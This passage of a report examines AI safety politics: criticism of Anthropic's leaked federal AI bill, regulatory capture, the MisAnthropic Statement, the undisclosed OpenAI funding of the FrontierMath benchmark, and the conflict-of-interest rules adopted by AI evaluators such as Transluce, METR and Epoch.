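Outside evaluators would check companies' models and report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

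Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found two large weaknesses. First, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Second, blocking a model would be very difficult, because the court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that judges would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of failing to block the model.

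The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so not all the critics opposed overriding state laws in every case. Anthropic's draft went further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding so many state rules should at least let federal regulators update the standards. Hashim did think some parts of Anthropic's draft were better than the FRONTIER Act, such as the provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

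Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He defended the court's role as protection against abuse of the power to halt a model, but promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that Cimino's comparison with workplace safety is wrong, because nobody can undo a permanent loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards.

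Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and the ban on other agencies suspending models would have protected the company from another attack. Wanting that protection is a more ordinary motive than planning to corner the market, but it still led Anthropic to ask for a weaker law than many safety groups wanted.

Calvin then listed nine complaints about Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a revised safety policy that no longer committed the company to pause on its own. In reply, Amodei called four of them ordinary business and agreed that three others, including the draft bill, "could have been handled better", in Mowshowitz's summary. He also listed costly things the company had done for safety, such as strict filters against biological weapons and support for export controls, and praised Calvin's investigative work.

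The quarrel is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't control what these groups say. Hashim's criticism may be the most telling, because the main funder of his publication, Transformer, is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors invested early in Anthropic. A month before Anthropic's shares went on sale, he accused the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also links to criticism by Alex Bores, the candidate Public First spent about $15 million to support. If the final version of the bill is weak, Public First Action will have to choose between opposing it and staying on good terms with Anthropic, which gave it $40 million.

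### Who gains from safety rules?

A company can capture regulation by getting rules that hurt its rivals, which is what Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. It can also do so by weakening rules that would restrain it, which is what critics of the leaked bill mostly accuse Anthropic of.

Rules that cost every company the same amount hurt small rivals most. Suppose hiring evaluators, writing reports and running a compliance office costs any AI company $20 million a year. The table shows how much of a company's research budget this would take, with no exemptions and with the size limit Anthropic proposed in June 2026.

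| Yearly spending on AI research | Cost with no exemptions | Cost with Anthropic's size limit |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| $2 billion | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| $100 million | 20 percent | Nothing |

The size limit would cover only companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The small start-up in the table would therefore be exempt, which answers the usual form of the complaint.

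This doesn't answer every form of the charge. The company spending $2 billion pays ten times as large a share of its research budget as the biggest company, and it is the more likely threat to OpenAI or Anthropic. A company just under the limit also has a reason to stay under it or sell itself to a larger rival. Huxiu's writer concludes that latecomers would have to buy an expensive "ticket" to compete. The assumed cost of $20 million isn't very expensive at 1 percent of the $2 billion company's research budget, but real costs could be several times higher.

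The only estimate at hand is that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. It comes from an earlier essay by Scott Alexander, as paraphrased in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. If the added cost rises in proportion to training costs, it burdens a newcomer no more than a large company. If most of it is fixed, a newcomer could pay a higher percentage than the average of 1 or 2 percent.

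A size limit does little about burdens that depend on how a company works. A company that runs a model on its own computers can manage a duty to be able to shut it down, but this is close to impossible for a company that lets anyone download the model, because it can't control the copies. Meta released its models for download, so despite its size it shared small companies' objection to SB 1047. Start-ups that built products on Meta's free models also had reason to worry, even if the law never applied to them directly.

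The capture argument would be stronger if developers themselves needed a licence. A rich company can wait eight months for permission to release a model, while a start-up might run out of money. Companies could also lobby officials over each decision, and established companies would have the most experience of dealing with those officials. Sam Altman suggested this kind of licence to the US Senate in 2023, which gave critics one of their better pieces of evidence. But SB 1047 did not require developers to have a licence, and OpenAI opposed the bill.

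The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, which Anthropic's draft would not have done. Licensing could reduce the number of evaluators and raise their fees, which would weigh more on the smaller companies covered by the law. Anthropic's draft would therefore probably have made evaluations cheaper for its rivals as well as for itself. A company trying mainly to burden its competitors would have required licences. Anthropic might still gain less directly, because it already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators. Huxiu's writer expects that requirements like these could be added to government contracts, where Anthropic would have a head start.

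In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said that supporters of rules against catastrophic risk had thought too little about how regulatory capture might make the risk worse. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a 2025 paper in the journal AI & Society argues that safety rules are especially easy for powerful companies to exploit. This is plausible, since the companies have much of the knowledge needed to write the rules. The danger of capture gives safety groups a reason to examine each rule they support, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid them to support it.

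Researchers at four universities, including Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon, studied how companies try to influence AI policy. They read 100 news stories published between 2023 and 2025, around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted 27 known patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. One of the most common patterns was trying to shape how officials see an issue, mainly by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. Another was breaking or stretching laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

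Most of this pressure was for fewer rules, not for rules that would keep rivals out. The study can't show how common pressure to keep rivals out is, because it counts what journalists reported, and they rarely report a company's quiet request for a favorable clause. The stories also predate the warnings of 2026. Still, the study suggests that someone looking for corporate influence on AI policy should spend at least as much time on groups that oppose regulation as on groups that want it.

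### Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026 Alexander attacked the idea that fear of AI is a corporate invention. His first argument was that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He relies on a 2024 survey of researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Over half of the 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something about as bad, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

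A survey of this kind can mislead if worried people are more likely to answer it, and an academic may have a company grant or hope for a company job. Alexander also gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey is strong evidence that outsiders are worried but can't show that they are as worried as insiders. His examples of individuals are more useful. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, the two who warn of catastrophe, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have no company to promote. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio had a company affiliation, which is slightly inaccurate because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could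 speak out.

His second argument is that Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow down together looks like an old idea rather than one invented for investors. Amodei's worries go back to 2013. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who sketched a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Brockman has since given $25 million to the main super PAC that opposes strict rules, which is consistent with Hedley's account.

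Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and he has a point. A company that wants rules against its rivals could warn about fraud or faulty products. Warning that its own product might kill everyone gives governments a reason to shut it down, and Anthropic had to repeat that warning to people buying its shares. The argument is weaker against a less dramatic version of the charge, in which sincere people discover that their fears are good for business. Anthropic warned of catastrophe for years and still came to be valued at $1.5 trillion. Its reputation for caution may have helped it hire staff and win customers who wanted a careful supplier.

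Even if Alexander is right about every company leader, a nonprofit could still soften its criticism of Amodei because it hopes for a gift from his employees. Finding out whether money has changed what such groups say requires looking at what they do when they disagree with a company that matters to their donors.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The clearest occasion of that kind came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it has itself called dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power". The Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined" the coalition behind the statement. But six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter,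 *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The statement's website doesn't name an organiser, although its contact addresses belong to the center. People deciding whether to sign should have been told who was running it, just as children's charities should have been told about OpenAI's part in its coalition.

The center also explained its charges, saying that in February Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own and that it was now presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and was still trying to create a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety.

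About 90 names appeared on the website at the launch, including leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Midas Project. Many of the other signatories were academics with no obvious stake. A few others had a commercial stake, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed, so we can't assume that everyone on the list wants stricter rules.

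Two signatures are especially relevant to the influence of money. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, whose only funder is Coefficient and which hopes the Anthropic listing will bring new money into the field. Mark Nitzberg runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which has a recent grant from Good Ventures. Like the posts on Luke Muehlhauser's list of critical grantees, their signatures show that people who depend on this money can attack Anthropic. But $108 million of Resolution's grant was already guaranteed when Irving signed, which is more security than most groups have.

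No leader of METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Encode was on the list at the launch. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, says that other groups agreed with the statement in private but would not sign because they feared for their relationships or their funding. He did not name the groups, so his account cannot be checked with them. Hendrycks is also a party to the dispute. He wanted signatures, and it suits him better if groups refused out of fear than out of disagreement. He has also faced questions about his own financial stake in the AI security company Gray Swan.

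Groups had other reasons not to sign. METR had a team inside Anthropic until three weeks before the petition, and an evaluator that publicly calls a company reckless will find it harder to look impartial in its next report. Some people may consider OpenAI more dangerous and dislike a petition that singles out Anthropic. Others may not have wanted to sign alongside Verdon. A missing signature proves little, since Calvin didn't sign either, and he had spent October attacking Anthropic in public.

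A single group could confirm Hendrycks's claim by saying on the record that it wanted to sign but held back because of a donor. Emails from the week of the statement would be stronger evidence, because people may misremember their motives. A funder's message discouraging a signature would be stronger still, since it would show pressure and not only fear of it. Without such evidence, a researcher could promise anonymity and ask the staff of, say, 40 safety groups whether they agreed with the statement and why they did or didn't sign. If those who agreed were much less likely to sign when they depended on Coefficient or needed access to Anthropic's models, Hendrycks would probably be right about part of the field. The survey would have to record funding and access separately, because a group that keeps quiet to protect its access isn't necessarily protecting its income.

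### Respectability and staff

Some critics think the safety movement helps the companies more than they help it. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic among positions "handpicked" to help solve the world's most pressing problems. They included an IT support job and product engineering work, which did little for safety. After a complaint, the charity removed one listing but kept most of the rest.

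In the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one reader complained that the safety community had created the AI race, and another urged effective altruists to give up their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". This criticism doesn't depend on secret payments. A talented engineer who joins Anthropic on a safety charity's advice is very valuable to the company, and so is the impression that people who fear AI approve of Anthropic. Steven Adler tried to correct that impression when he told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

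Defenders of working at the companies reply that someone has to be inside to notice problems. They can point to Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, who would have had less to reveal if they had never joined, and to the 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July statement. But the signatures didn't stop the company from building more powerful models, and an employee who stays adds to its abilities. Bengio's advice to such employees, according to an October 2026 headline in Transformer, was "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

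## What rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest have safety groups adopted?

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a hard mathematics test without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch has since become more open about its funders, and several evaluators have published rules on conflicts of interest. The rules differ on whether a group may take company money, and no outside body checks that the groups follow them. Most of the rules rely on disclosure, which experiments suggest is a weak safeguard by itself.

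### The test that OpenAI owned

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems used to measure AI models' mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the test. OpenAI also received the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was keeping back as a check. Epoch may test any company's models on the set and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else.

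OpenAI could therefore run the test privately as often as it liked, while its competitors had to rely on Epoch. Private access would be useful even if OpenAI never trained a model on the problems. A developer can build several small versions of a model, score each one and continue with whichever does best. An outside test of the finished model gives the developer much less guidance.

The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch added the company's name on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25 percent. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email so that nothing would leak to AI companies.

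Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funder and OpenAI's access to the data. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later gave a slightly different account, saying that it needed permission to name OpenAI in public but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them this, without naming the company. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's identity and its access to the data, but that would not explain why so many contributors knew nothing. Epoch had also asked for permission before the November launch and could have delayed the launch until it got an answer.

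Besiroglu said that a set of problems OpenAI had not seen served as a safeguard. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set, so it could not yet confirm o3's score. Glazer believed the score was genuine. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

OpenAI did secretly pay Epoch, and it had power over what Epoch could say. There is no evidence that Epoch changed any scores to please OpenAI. Epoch has not published the sum, but one reader estimated from its job advertisements that the test cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Another reader objected only to the concealment, not to the payment or OpenAI's access, because some contributors would have refused to take part if they had known.

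### What Epoch publishes now

Epoch AI promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access from the start of future projects. Epoch's *Funders* now lists its work with outside organisations as well as its large donations. It lists OpenAI three times, for the original test, a 2026 audit of the test's data and a tool for checking answers to unsolved problems. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small pilot for Anthropic.

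The list gives no amounts for this work and may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers can see that OpenAI is a repeat client but not what share of Epoch's income it provides. Epoch says it prefers projects where it has full editorial independence and can publish the results. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors do not subsidise AI companies.

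Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that this will give it more money in a future where its work matters most. The investments give an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in AI companies doing well. Epoch volunteered this information, but it doesn't say which shares it owns or how much they are worth.

### A founder's shares

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had a personal investment in Gray Swan, a company he co-founded that sells AI security tools. When Gray Swan launched in July 2024, the center's campaign arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that the bill would require outside audits and that Gray Swan's tools seemed suited to producing the data for them.

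Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether companies had done what they said, much as an accounting firm does, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditing firm of that kind would still need test data, which one of Gray Swan's products could supply. The objection was fair, because a law requiring audits could benefit a company that sells to auditors even if it never conducts an audit itself.

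The article was less convincing about Hendrycks's influence over the bill. It said the campaign arm had effectively written it. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the campaign arm before moving to Encode, said the campaign arm gave technical advice while Senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires also had to correct a claim that a new state agency would choose the auditors.

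On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company took no position on the bill and said it would not become an auditor. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, valued the AI company shares Hendrycks gave away at about $20 million. That estimate is uncertain, because Alexander sympathises with the bill's sponsors and shares in a new private company are hard to value. But even a tenth of that sum would be a lot to give up, and someone promoting the bill to get rich would probably have kept the shares.

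Fortune (2024) describes fierce opposition to the bill from the technology industry, including Marc Andreessen, so some of those who welcomed the accusation had their own investments to protect. Hendrycks still held the shares when he testified for the bill on 2 July. Selling or giving them away removed the conflict for the last two months of the campaign, but not for the period when the center was helping to shape the bill. The center could have avoided most of the trouble by requiring its leaders to declare such investments before it backed any legislation.

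### Refuse the money, publish it or charge for the work

The simplest rule is to refuse company money. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that researches AI's effects on society, does this. METR goes further and also refuses donations from the staff of frontier AI companies. A single recorded payment is enough to show that a group has broken such a rule. But these rules reduce a group's income, which can make it more dependent on one foundation, and a ban on company money does not by itself exclude donors who own AI shares.

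Apollo Research sells evaluations to AI companies and has rules for managing the conflict of interest this creates. Fees give an evaluator some independence from donors, but customers can take their business elsewhere. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating.

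Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. An earlier proposal in Tech Policy Press also recommended a common fund, but suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start it. The Forum belongs to AI companies, so they would have early influence over the fund, which Kalkar and colleagues want to rule out. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could receive money from such a fund.

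Transluce has a rule between these two. It may take company money and sell evaluations. Its policy makes several promises:

- No funder gets editorial control or can forbid a line of research.
- Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies and their employees each year.
- It says when a company has paid for an evaluation, and requires the company to say so too.
- Nobody may evaluate a company's systems if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse, partner or dependant.
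- Published findings state whether Transluce has received money from the company, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.

The mention of competitors is especially useful because donations from Anthropic's employees made up almost a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025, so a Transluce report that criticised OpenAI would have to disclose those donations. OpenAI's lawyers were looking for this kind of connection when they asked the company's critics whether their backers held shares in its competitors.

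Donors who work at AI companies do not necessarily want lenient evaluations. AVERI, which works on standards for AI auditing, openly accepts money from employees of leading AI companies. The Decoder quotes its founder, the former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage, as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true of many, but they could still be more eager to expose a rival than their own employer.

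Grant-makers have an additional duty to disclose relationships as well as money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed its personal ties to OpenAI's staff. Such disclosure helps the public, but it may help applicants even more. A group that wants to criticise a company should be able to find out whether the official judging its application is related to someone who works there, and to ask for a different official.

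### A common standard without an inspector

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, published a common standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, Transluce, RAND and AVERI.

AEF-1 sets conditions for a particular evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what it asks for:

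- **Access:** the evaluator can at least put its own questions to the model, and ideally examine how the model works inside.
- **Resources:** it has enough time and computing power to explore unexpected results.
- **Autonomy:** it decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the findings.
- **Transparency:** it explains its methods.

Under Requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy for their independent evaluations. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member directly owns shares in it. The requirement allows very different policies. METR and Transluce both belong to the forum, although METR refuses donations from AI company staff and Transluce gets more than a third of its revenue from them.

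Transluce says it designed its policy to be consistent with requirement 2.3. METR (2025) reports that its staff contributed to the standard. The European AI Office, which enforces EU rules on the most powerful models, has endorsed AEF-1's main provisions. Neither Apollo nor Epoch is among the forum's founders. Being a founder does not prove that a group's evaluations meet the standard.

Nobody outside the forum has the job of checking whether evaluators follow the standard. Kalkar and colleagues write that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit AI evaluators don't exist yet. Outsiders can see whether an evaluator has published a policy, but they usually can't see whether a researcher declared a spouse's shares or who decided that the shares were too few to matter. The evaluators wrote the standard and judge their own compliance with it, which is close to what they criticise AI companies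 for doing.

Adan and colleagues find a different limitation. AEF-1 assumes that an evaluator already has access to the model, and covers only whether conditions were good enough for one evaluation, not whether the evaluator could carry on if the company withdrew its support. Adan and colleagues therefore count a company's free credits as giving an evaluator only partial control of its resources, because the company can take them back. They count a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. That is reasonable for a three-year grant in its first year, but less so when the grant is about to expire and the evaluator has no other large donor.

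New state laws may provide some of the missing checks. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law, passed in September 2026, that lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. AI companies do not have to use the designated evaluators. A separate California law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. The Illinois law could have the most effect because its audits are mandatory, but much depends on what "financially independent" means. A strict reading might exclude an auditor whose only income is the company's fee.

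### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

The best evidence on how funding affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that a product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies favoured a product, about 67 out of 100 industry-funded studies would. The conclusions of industry-funded studies also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias was in how researchers described their findings.

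In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that AI research faces the same danger. Hiscott, who also writes for the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. That figure does not measure how the ties affect research. The comparison with medicine is closest for an evaluator paid by the company it is testing. It is weaker for Transluce, which receives donations from individual employees, and weaker still for a foundation that owns some Anthropic shares and also funds malaria nets.

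Disclosure is supposed to let readers allow for bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, others when it was high. In some cases the person guessing knew how the adviser was paid.

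Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who knew about the incentive trusted the advice less, guessing about $6 below it instead of $3. But this didn't fully offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were still higher than those of people who didn't know. The researchers thought advisers exaggerated partly because they expected people to discount their advice, and partly because they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

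Professional evaluators differ greatly from students guessing the value of a jar, because they have reputations to protect and their readers can compare reports. But the experiment does show that disclosure can backfire when readers can't check the advice. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic were in a similar position.

Experts may not use disclosures well either. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some reviewers saw the authors' conflicts of interest and others did not. The information made no difference to how the reviewers rated 1,480 manuscripts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper that went through the RAND Corporation's review process, says research has shown that reviewers look more closely when they know about authors' conflicts. The trial casts doubt on that claim. But RAND also gave its reviewers specific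 questions, such as whether the scoring method could favour the authors' interests. Such questions may work better than a general warning, because reviewers then know what to look for.

Disclosure rules can do more good before anyone gives advice, by discouraging conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports later experiments in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it. Epoch might have done the same if it had been obliged to tell every mathematician that OpenAI would own their problems. It would have had to seek a different funder, negotiate better terms or risk losing contributors.

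### Ties that slip through

The rules work best when an evaluator's own staff own shares in an AI company. The table shows how Transluce's policy, one of the most detailed, applies to several other ties with an AI company.

| Tie | Treatment under Transluce's policy |
|---|---|
| A current employee of the company donates | Counts towards the published percentage |
| A former employee who still owns shares donates | Does not count |
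| An employee donates through a fund that hides the donor's name | The policy doesn't mention such gifts |
| A Transluce researcher used to work there and still has valuable shares | The researcher cannot evaluate the company |
| A researcher's close friend works there | The researcher should report it if it could be a conflict; Transluce decides what to do |
| A researcher hopes to get a job there | No specific rule |

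The policy is therefore stricter about former employees who work for Transluce than about those who fund it. For example, Epoch names Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an AI investment fund, as the donor of $200,000 for a new test. Transluce's definition would not count such a gift as money from an AI company employee, although his business depends on how the industry performs. Transluce could close this gap by asking large donors whether they own significant amounts of AI stock, wherever they work.

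Groups can still disclose gifts that come through donor-advised funds. Epoch labels three of its donations as coming through such funds and names the donors, including Jaan Tallinn. The fund may keep a donor's name off public tax records, but the recipient often knows it and can ask for permission to publish it. If the donor refuses, the group could report the gift as anonymous and say whether the donor has ties to an AI company. A group that doesn't know who the donor is could at least publish the total of such gifts.

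Friendships are harder to write rules about. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff, who often share professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. They suggest that evaluators should expect and manage bias, as forensic laboratories do, and record how each finding follows from the evidence. A second evaluator from outside the same circle could then look for places where the first may have been too generous to the company.

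*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests cooling-off periods for evaluators who work inside AI companies, to stop them from taking one company's secrets to another. If the same rule barred evaluators for, say, a year from joining a company they had just assessed, it would also give them less reason to please a future employer. But it might make evaluators harder to recruit, since they already give up much higher salaries by not taking jobs at AI companies.
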